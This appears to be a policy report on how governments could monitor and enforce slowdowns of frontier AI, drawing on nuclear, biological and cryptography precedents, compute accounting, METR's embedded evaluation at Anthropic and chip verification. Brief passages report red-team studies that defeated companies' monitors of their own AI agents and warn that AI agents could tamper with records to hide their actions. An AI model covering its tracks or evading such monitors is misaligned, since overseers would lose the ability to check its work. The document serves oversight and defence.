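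The plan would make inspectors' job far simpler, because any uranium plant outside the authority's control would be a violation. They would not have to decide what the plant was for, as they would under an ordinary agreement. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if a government seized those on its territory, the others would know before it could build many bombs.

One of the boundaries was less secure than the consultants thought. They expected producers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing it with other forms of the same element, making it useless for bombs without difficult reprocessing. This works reasonably well for uranium but not for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium from a power reactor. The consultants had expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as knowledge grew, and a similar plan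 for AI would need a way to redraw that line quickly.

No country ever tried the plan. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American version to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and it was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

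The later system relies much more on inspection. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons may run their own uranium plants if the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect them. This arrangement proved weak in Iraq, where inspectors visited the declared sites during the 1980s but learned the extent of the secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Sandberg attributes much of this to controls on materials and key components, and to political pressure more than to law.

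Applied to AI, the Acheson-Lilienthal report's division would put a single international body in charge of frontier training and leave other work to companies. Chips are a bottleneck somewhat like uranium, but factories keep making more of them and nobody can denature them. The United States could not get agreement in 1946 even though it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and today several companies in two rival countries would have to give up their projects.

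### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. It does not ban research as such. A country may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but may not fill bombs with it. The treaty provides for no routine inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

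The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, was also setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly developed weapons while publicly making drugs and vaccines. The wider weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued until around 1992. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe layers of cover stories that left many employees believing they worked on medicine or defence.

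In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it, and some outside scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed, and a team of American and Russian scientists then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

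Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could make the same objection to inspectors who wanted to read their code.

The case shows that large secret projects do not always leak. Thousands of people knew enough to expose this one, but for about fifteen years none of them gave Western governments convincing proof. A democracy would probably find such a secret harder to keep. AI rules could also have a weakness like the treaty's exception for defence. If a law stopped capability research but exempted safety research, an inspector would have to decide why a company was doing an experiment, much as an inspector under the treaty would have to decide why a laboratory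 was growing anthrax.

Most other members seem to have complied, and Sandberg attributes the limited spread of biological weapons partly to a strong taboo. The United States renounced them in 1969, before there was a treaty, after its officials concluded that they added little to nuclear weapons.

### Cryptography

Governments tried to keep strong encryption to themselves for much of the Cold War. Between 1970 and 1974, British intelligence staff worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Their employer kept the work secret until 1997, but the central ideas became public within a few years because American academics found the same methods independently and published them in 1976 and 1977.

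In 1978 the US government issued a secrecy order on a cryptographic invention by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. Researchers later agreed to submit papers to the National Security Agency for voluntary review, but they could ignore its advice. Sandberg notes that secrecy orders on patents have been better at keeping inventions from the public and discouraging later work on them. Inventors who want a patent have to show the government their idea before they can profit from it, whereas academics can publish without doing so.

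Export controls on encryption lasted longer. The State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, so companies generally sold weaker versions with 40-bit keys abroad. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying values on borrowed computers. A free encryption program called PGP spread over the internet after 1991. Its supporters printed the source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

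The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in commercial products, which may have helped the intelligence agencies. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, weak keys.

An algorithm for training AI more efficiently can spread in the same way, because it may fit on a page. But anyone with a home computer could use PGP, while building a frontier model with the latest methods still takes a very large number of chips. The failure of the cryptography rules is therefore strong evidence against relying on secrecy alone, but weaker evidence against rules that also cover hardware.

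### Which rules held?

| Case | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Who had to obey | Did researchers support the rule? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Rarely | Mostly academics with one main funder | Largely, since they had proposed it | Yes, with small breaches |
| Gain-of-function research | Rarely | Holders of federal grants | Divided | Mostly, but not for private work |
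| Partial test ban | Usually, from a distance | Three nuclear powers at first | Divided | Yes, among those powers |
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Probably, for mines and large plants | Every country | Many nuclear scientists did | Never tried |
| Biological weapons ban | Rarely | Every member country | Irrelevant in the Soviet Union | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Cryptography controls | Often, but too late | Anyone with a computer | Mostly opposed | No |

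The ability to detect tests from a distance was enough to sustain the test ban between enemies who did not trust each other. The biologists of 1974 followed their rule without outside detection because they had written it themselves and could expect it to end. Neither condition held for Soviet biological weapons, because other countries could not see inside the laboratories and the state that employed the scientists wanted the weapons. Detection also has to come early enough for governments to act. American officials knew that PGP had reached other countries, but by then they could not reverse its spread.

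Having few participants helped restrictions succeed but did not guarantee it. The test ban needed the agreement of only three governments, and it survived without France and China. But a single government was enough to undermine the biological weapons treaty.

AI developers resemble the biologists in that more than 1,200 employees of leading companies have asked for the ability to slow down. But those employees do not control their companies, which have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did. Researchers' consent may therefore help a government enforce a rule at home, where employees can report violations, but it is a poor basis for trusting a rival state.

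Six cases are too few, and their technologies too different, to settle how much each of these conditions matters. But they suggest that a milder rule isn't always easier to check. The test ban was milder than a complete ban and easier to check, because the negotiators left out the tests they could not reliably detect. The exception for defensive work also made the biological weapons ban milder, but it made violations much harder to prove. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the most drastic of the six, would have given inspectors the simplest task, which was to check whether anyone outside the authority was running a uranium mine or plant.

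## What would a state have to monitor to enforce each kind of restraint?

A government can demand records from companies at home, question their staff under oath and punish executives who lie, but it lacks these powers abroad. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because companies would fear legal action. The next section covers the much harder task of checking on a rival state.

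Legal threats work only if inspectors can detect when a company breaks the rule. They need to see different things for different kinds of rules, and a milder rule may require them to see more than a stricter one.

### A full halt: chips and electricity

A halt to AI development is easiest to check if the chips are switched off too. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips draws well over 100 megawatts, so an inspector can tell from an electricity meter whether it is running, without knowing anything about AI. But few people want to switch off the services that customers already use. In AI Futures Project's version of a halt, companies keep serving outside customers and leave any remaining chips idle. An inspector would then have to confirm that the chips in use were serving customers and not training a model.

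Suppose a site's records cover 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Customers' requests account for 60 million and the chips stood idle for 10 million, which leaves two million unexplained, perhaps only because of measurement error. A training run that kept all 100,000 chips busy for 100 days would use 240 million chip-hours. At two million a month, that run would take ten years. Even rough records can therefore rule out a secret frontier run at that site.

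They cannot rule out small experiments. The 1,601 training attempts by Anthropic's automated alignment researchers used only about 800 chip-hours, so two million chip-hours would be enough to repeat the whole project 2,500 times. A halt on large training runs is simple to check, unlike a halt on every improvement. Companies might also produce training data during the halt to use once it ends, which AI Futures Project considers one of the biggest weaknesses of this approach.

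Meters help only at sites the government knows about, so it would need a register of large data centres. It could compare the register with chip sales, which IFP already wants the US Commerce Department to track.

### A pace limit: dates and uses

To enforce a waiting period, an inspector needs to know when each model finished training and what staff have used it for since. Outsiders usually know neither. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three recent unreleased models while examining Anthropic's internal data. One had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. If a rule barred models from assisting AI research for nine months after training, the first could not have been used for it until April 2027, but only someone with inside access would have known when the nine months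 began.

The auditor also has to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some trial and error. Enforcement is simpler if the law has no exemptions, since an auditor can search the research teams' activity logs for any use of a model that is too new. If the law exempts safety research, testing and monitoring, the auditor has to judge the purpose of each use.

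Nobody could read all the logs, but an auditor could take a sample. If she reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no violation, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one session in a thousand breaks the rule. At a company with a million sessions a day, there could still be nearly a thousand violations daily. Sampling can show whether a practice is widespread, but it can miss the few sessions that matter most. AI auditors could read far more, and AI Futures Project points out that people can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards, which would help protect a company's secrets.

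Enforcing a ceiling on training compute requires less inside knowledge. The inspector needs to know how many operations went into training each model, including those for any earlier model it started from, but not what anyone used it for.

### An allocation rule: shares of compute

An allocation rule requires records that assign every job on a company's chips to a purpose. Service to customers is the easiest share to check, because customers pay for it and have their own records. An auditor would also have to confirm that the company was not training models on its customers' data. For the safety share, AI Futures Project would rely mostly on a duty to publish rather than on judgement. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify the shares if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access.

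A limit on the number of chips a company may use for capability research is harder to check when it is stricter, because the records have to be more accurate. Suppose the records of a company with 100,000 chips are wrong by 3,000. That error could hide use 60% over the limit if the law allows 5,000 chips, but only 6% over if it allows 50,000.

### A method mandate: training practice and evidence

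The checks an inspector must make depend on the form of the safety mandate. To enforce a ban on showing a model's reasoning to automated graders, she has to read the training code and confirm that the company ran that code and no other. Enforcing a required test result means testing models before release. If the mandate requires a safety case, she needs the evidence behind each claim and enough expertise to notice what is missing.

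A company's safeguard may also work less well than its description suggests. METR lists two studies that each spent three weeks trying to defeat a system that a company uses to detect misbehaviour by its own AI agents. In the first, published in March, a METR employee tested part of Anthropic's system. In the second, published in October, another METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's. Both studies found new vulnerabilities. If a law merely required companies to have such a system, an inspector who only read the documents would probably have passed both companies.

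AI agents could also tamper with the records that inspectors rely on. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up what they have done, and it wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

### A research restriction: people, projects and publications

Article IX of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would have each country create or empower a domestic agency to enforce restrictions on research. Its officials would stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them which work is restricted. They would also impose penalties and receive reports of accidental discoveries.

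An international division could interview researchers and check their employment, as Scher and colleagues suggest, and could also monitor their whereabouts. It could place auditors in high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research and some whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted work.

The number of people a state would have to monitor depends on what the law forbids. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous amount of compute to develop a frontier model. A government could interview that many people without building a large surveillance system. But a better training method might come from any of the leading companies' roughly 5,000 technical staff or the 70,000 people at the top conferences. If one official could follow the work of 50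 researchers, the government would need three officials for 150 people, 100 for the companies' staff and 1,400 for everyone at the conferences.

| Kind of rule | What somebody must observe | Who looks, and with what access | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Chips, electricity and whether busy chips serve customers | Inspectors with meters, site visits and usage records | Whether a small job improves a frontier model |
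| Pace limit | When each model finished training and what staff use it for | Auditors with activity logs and access like an employee's | Whether a use counts as AI research |
| Allocation rule | Chip-hours by purpose, and published results | Auditors with compute records and customer accounts | Whether work counts as safety research, unless publication replaces that test |
| Method mandate | Training code, test results and the evidence for safety claims | Technical experts with access to code, models and engineers | Whether a test or argument is good enough |
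| Research restriction | Researchers, projects, funding and papers | A domestic agency with research plans and interviews | Whether an idea belongs to a forbidden category |

### Is milder restraint easier to check?

A milder rule can be harder to enforce than a ban, because some of what it permits looks like what it forbids. Each exemption eases the burden on companies but gives inspectors more to check. Under a ban on training large models, any large training run is a violation. If companies may train them for approved purposes, an inspector has to find out the purpose of each run. If they may train them with good safeguards, she has to understand the safeguards.

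The claim is more plausible when the mild and strict versions of a restraint differ only in a number. In the compute example, a state can rely on less precise records when the permitted share is larger. Similarly, restricting research on one narrow method affects fewer people than restricting research on all better training methods, although officials still have to read some lawful work to determine what the restriction covers.

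Milder rules also give companies less reason to cheat. A company that cares only about money will obey if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) exceeds its gain from cheating. With a fine of $10 billion, deterring a violation worth $100 million takes a chance of detection just above 1%, but deterring one worth $5 billion takes a chance above 50%. A state could therefore use fewer inspections to enforce a rule that costs companies little to follow. Fines might not deter a company that expects its next model to bring it enormous power, however large they are. A government that adopts a full halt because it fears a catastrophe may also need to detect the first violation, while one late safety report under a milder law would do little harm.

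Rules that apply only after a threshold require monitoring that is easy to overlook. IFP's version of pacing, for example, would restrict nothing at first, but somebody would have to keep measuring how close each company was to the threshold.

A government with few experts could probably enforce a strict but clear rule, such as a ceiling on large training runs or a fixed wait with no exemptions, more reliably than a lenient rule that required companies to take adequate care.

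### Reports, records, tests and whistleblowers

A reporting duty requires the least monitoring by the government, because the company collects the information. Existing US state laws leave large gaps. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. Two federal bills introduced in the summer of 2026 would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research.

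Neither of these duties would show a regulator how a company divides its compute. IFP considers such figures valuable and wants companies to publish them voluntarily. It would legally require companies to publish only information about how they manage risk. To enforce an allocation rule, a state would have to demand at least a confidential report on compute and check it against independent figures, such as electricity bills, chip purchases and payments from customers. Companies would find it harder to keep up false reports if several outside organisations held records of the same activity.

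Capability tests can show whether a restriction is having the intended effect. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A regulator who tested only released models would also see the recent acceleration months late. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford observes that this acceleration appears only when the data include companies' unreleased models.

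Employees see these models first. SB 53 protects staff who report activities they reasonably believe are illegal or create a catastrophic danger, and a federal bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen such protection. Whistleblowers are most useful when the rule is clear, because an engineer can tell that her company is doing a forbidden training run but may disagree with colleagues about whether a safety case is adequate. Whistleblowers are far easier to protect in a democracy, but the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for years, so a state should not rely on whistleblowers alone.

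### METR's placement at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei made the use of embedded evaluators the first step of his September plan. They would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic may ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged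 material and model architecture details. METR may then explain publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

So far, only METR has the highest of three levels of access. Reviewers at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, study narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without it.

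These terms clearly improve on earlier ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could redact information about themselves and withdraw at any point. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another Anthropic risk report and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

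### What METR has found

The reviews of Anthropic that METR published between 15 October and 5 November came from separate engagements. The largest assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work began well before the embedded placement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment is still the best evidence of what outsiders can learn with good access.

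The assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered both figures very uncertain and thought the true speed could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

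If a law had limited companies to 1.5 times their earlier speed, METR's best estimate would suggest that Anthropic had broken it. But the company could point to the lower end of METR's range, and a court might well agree that nobody had proved a violation. Even after eleven weeks of privileged access, the evaluators could not have settled the case, but they could say when each of the recent models finished training. This is a strong reason to base a pace limit on dates rather than on the speed of progress.

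Inside access also showed how cautiously Anthropic had worded its public risk report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public report in August said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research. The private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

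METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If IFP's approach had been in force with a similar threshold, a regulator who read only the public report could have missed the moment to act. In May, METR (2026) had published a review of the same section of Anthropic's February report, in an original version and an updated one that anticipated changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

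But the public cannot check much of METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the conclusions harder to check, but says that revealing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing the details could worsen the danger that the evaluators were studying, but withholding them also protects Anthropic commercially. The embedded placement has narrower grounds for redaction, though some of the same evidence might still be redacted as details of model architecture.

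A government inspector could read the unredacted evidence and tell legislators whether it supports the published conclusion. Anthropic compares METR to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but the main weakness in this comparison is that bank supervisors are public officials who can compel a bank to cooperate. METR cannot order Anthropic to stop anything, and it has access because the company agreed to provide it. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators too, but this would not give the evaluators authority over training.

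Some restraints may also take more people to monitor than others. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, though he would rather have six than none. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says the number of evaluators should grow as the models become more capable. His criticism applies most strongly when evaluators have to look for danger anywhere in the company. Six people may be enough to check whether a company observed a 90-day wait.

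### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for the companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing.

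The accord could still help with enforcement later, because companies that already have internal controls and an outside auditor can adapt them to a new law. But auditors need a standard to check against, and frontier AI has no equivalent of the detailed rules used in financial accounting. Until a government or an independent body writes some, auditors will probably check whether a company follows its own policy, and a company with a weak policy could easily pass.

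### Does the US government have enough people?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious American body to do this work. IFP recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year and expects that managing a national response to automated research would require much more. It also wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies, organise outside evaluators and have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet.

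METR's experience gives a rough idea of the staff required. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the eleven-week assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take around a dozen people, and placing six evaluators at each company would take another thirty. CAISI could do both with less than a quarter of the 184 staff that IFP once proposed.

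Finding the right people would be harder than paying for the posts. The $84 million is about $457,000 per employee, but it also has to cover equipment, computing and outside contracts. Frontier companies compete for the same researchers, and the nonprofit METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly as much as CAISI would receive in a year. If the best evaluators stay in nonprofits, the government may have to hire those organisations to do the evaluations and use its own staff to decide how to act on the findings.

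### Which laws could support an order?

AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. This may be true in practice, since the companies are few and well known, but the legal basis is doubtful. The group itself says that an agency with the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely existing legal basis. It lets the president give priority to orders needed for national defence, allocate materials and collect information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order to require reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Some critics thought this stretched a law intended for defence supplies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An order to use chips less, or to reserve them for safety research, would stretch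 the act much further. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

Other statutes cover parts of the problem. The Commerce Department can control exports of chips and technology, and its rules can also apply when a company in the United States shares controlled technology with foreign staff. But export law would be a weak basis for telling a company what to do with its own chips at home. The Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies and act against those that deceive the public. It could pursue a developer that lied about its safety practices, but it could not use that power to set a waiting period.

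The Supreme Court has made it riskier for agencies to rely on broad readings of old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. In 2024 it ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. A national limit on AI training would be an obvious target for challenges based on both rulings. If a president acted without any statute, companies would cite the 1952 decision that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

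In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. A few closely regulated industries are exempt from this rule, but in 2015 the Court described that group narrowly. A new law could solve most of this problem by giving inspectors a quick way to obtain warrants, or by making access a condition of a licence to train frontier models. It should probably also state which records companies must keep, because a warrant only gives inspectors access to records that exist.

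AI Futures Project thinks action by a US state might be enough for some of its proposals. California already receives safety incident reports under SB 53 and could extend that system without waiting for the federal government. But a federal law could override it, and a state agency would have even more trouble hiring experts than CAISI does.

### How could monitoring do harm?

Research restrictions create the greatest danger of surveillance. Meters in a data centre reveal little about anyone's private life, while Article IX would let officials track the employment and whereabouts of people who have broken no law. Some would have worked on a topic before it was restricted, and others would work in a neighbouring field. Under the draft, reports should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but this limits who reads the information, not how much officials collect. A state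 could require a warrant to track an individual and leave everyone else free to move and change jobs without telling an official.

Checks on compute can also affect privacy if inspectors look at the content of network traffic. AI Futures Project notes that directly monitoring a data centre's network might expose customers' conversations, and that technical measures could only partly prevent this. To enforce a full halt, an inspector might need to know only the amount and destination of the traffic.

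A company's secrets are more likely to leak as more people see them, and an evaluator who works with several companies is an especially attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. To reduce the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only a small group can see the most sensitive material. AI Futures Project also lists representatives of other companies as possible auditors. They would understand the work very well, but their employers would gain the most from anything they learned.

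Governments could use monitoring to punish companies they dislike, especially under rules that rely on judgement, such as requirements for safety cases. AI Futures Project considers corruption easier to expose under a compute limit, because it is clear whether a company exceeded its share. But even then, officials could inspect one company every week and another once a year. The law could require the same inspection schedule for every frontier company and let companies challenge penalties before an independent court.

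The opposite danger is that companies gain influence over the people who check them. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to enter has a reason to stay on good terms with it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for assessing Anthropic's research but accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic is preparing to go public, so future evaluations could affect its market value and put evaluators under more pressure. A state could weaken this influence by charging every frontier company a fee, choosing the evaluators itself and regularly rotating them among companies. Rotation would make the evaluators more independent, but each would then know the secrets of several competitors.

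## Can restraint work if rival countries stay out or cheat?

A country can restrain its own AI companies without other countries' agreement, but only for as long as it is willing to let foreign companies gain on them. For the United States, the main foreign rivals are Chinese. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads in raw capability by about four to eight months, and that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

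The two figures differ because Chinese companies copy much of what American companies do. They distil American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' answers, and they use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies halted, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy. The figure for the lead fits an independent calculation by Epoch AI, which found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The one-year figure is a judgement by the group's forecasters and is much harder to check, because no leading country has ever stopped developing AI.

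If Chinese companies took a year to close a gap of four to eight months, they would be progressing at one third to two thirds of today's frontier pace. On that assumption, the American lead would last longer under a slowdown than under a halt.

| American pace | Time to catch up from 4 months behind | From 6 months behind | From 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
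| Quarter speed | 48 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| Half speed | Never | Never | 48 months |

The calculation makes the slowdown look better than it would be, because American companies that kept improving would give their rivals more to copy. But a government acting alone still has a reason to prefer a slowdown to a halt.

AI Futures Project thinks the United States could use the year to reduce the risk substantially, then speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. In practice the United States would have less than a year, because Chinese companies might keep their best models to themselves, so American officials could notice the danger late, and a new training run takes months to prepare and finish.

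### Does slowing the leader also slow its followers?

If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. AI Futures Project adds that American companies are far from secure against a foreign government. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost at once. Slowing down while rapidly improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead in superhuman AI.

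The weak point in this argument is that everything a follower needs to catch up already exists when the leader stops. American companies would probably keep selling access to their current models, so Chinese companies could go on distilling them until the two were about equal. They might therefore catch up in less than a year, and would slow down mainly after that, when they had to make progress without newer American models to follow. They would also have more reason to spend on original research, because they could expect to lead for the first time.

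A country that slows down early uses up some of a lead it may need later. AI Futures Project agrees that this is the obvious thing to expect, but thinks better security might outweigh the loss.

The United States could also try to slow a rival that refused to cooperate. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) suggests export controls, sabotage of key suppliers and cyberattacks that corrupt training runs. It also warns that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict, which is a good reason to use only export controls.

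The AI Futures Project expects restraint by one country to gain a year or so at most, and an international agreement to gain years or even decades. The longer gain depends on each side being able to check that the other is complying.

### What changes when states check each other?

A company can falsify its records, but a state can also spy on the inspectors, tamper with chips in its own data centres or interfere with equipment before it arrives. AI Futures Project thinks software checks alone might be enough for American companies, but wants sturdier hardware for checks between states. Two rival governments would also have to agree on the auditors. If a crisis forced them to act before they had prepared, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, because otherwise neither could be confident that the other had stopped.

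Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the policing of AI chips into three tasks: making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They consider monitored chips manageable because inspectors can, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole site. They think new chips are manageable too, because few firms can make them or their parts. Only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

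### Finding hidden chips

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it searched just for large sites.

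Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on a small building. In one test, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they cannot rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

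How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Among the treaty proposals compared, the limit on a training run ranges from 10²⁴ operations, in MIRI's draft, to 10²⁷. The table shows how soon a hidden site could exceed each limit if every chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

| Hidden H100 chips | What might give the site away | Time to exceed 10²⁴ | Time to exceed 10²⁵ | Time to exceed 10²⁷ |
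|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost nothing visible from outside | 10 months | 8 years | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | Very little | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment, unless disguised | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Size, cooling and power supply | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The milder limit is far easier to enforce. To break the highest ceiling within a year, a government would have to hide nearly 100,000 chips, but it could break the lowest with a site that looks like an ordinary office. As algorithms improve, though, the ceiling has to come down, and smaller and smaller sites could break it.

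Training across scattered sites makes the search harder still, because no single site has to be large. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are tiny by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly.

### What are the known chips doing?

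Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and set up cameras to check that nobody removes them. A chip can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracts it can answer from somewhere else.

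Governments could practise verification before they had a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing verification methods on American export controls, for example live video tours of data centres in which the auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go.

Telling training from inference is harder than counting chips. Software has recognised training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but according to Ansari nobody has systematically tested it on people trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart favour making large training runs impractical. Training requires chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot only has to send users text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict the group's outside connection, so that it could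 serve customers but not efficiently join a larger training run. They would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code.

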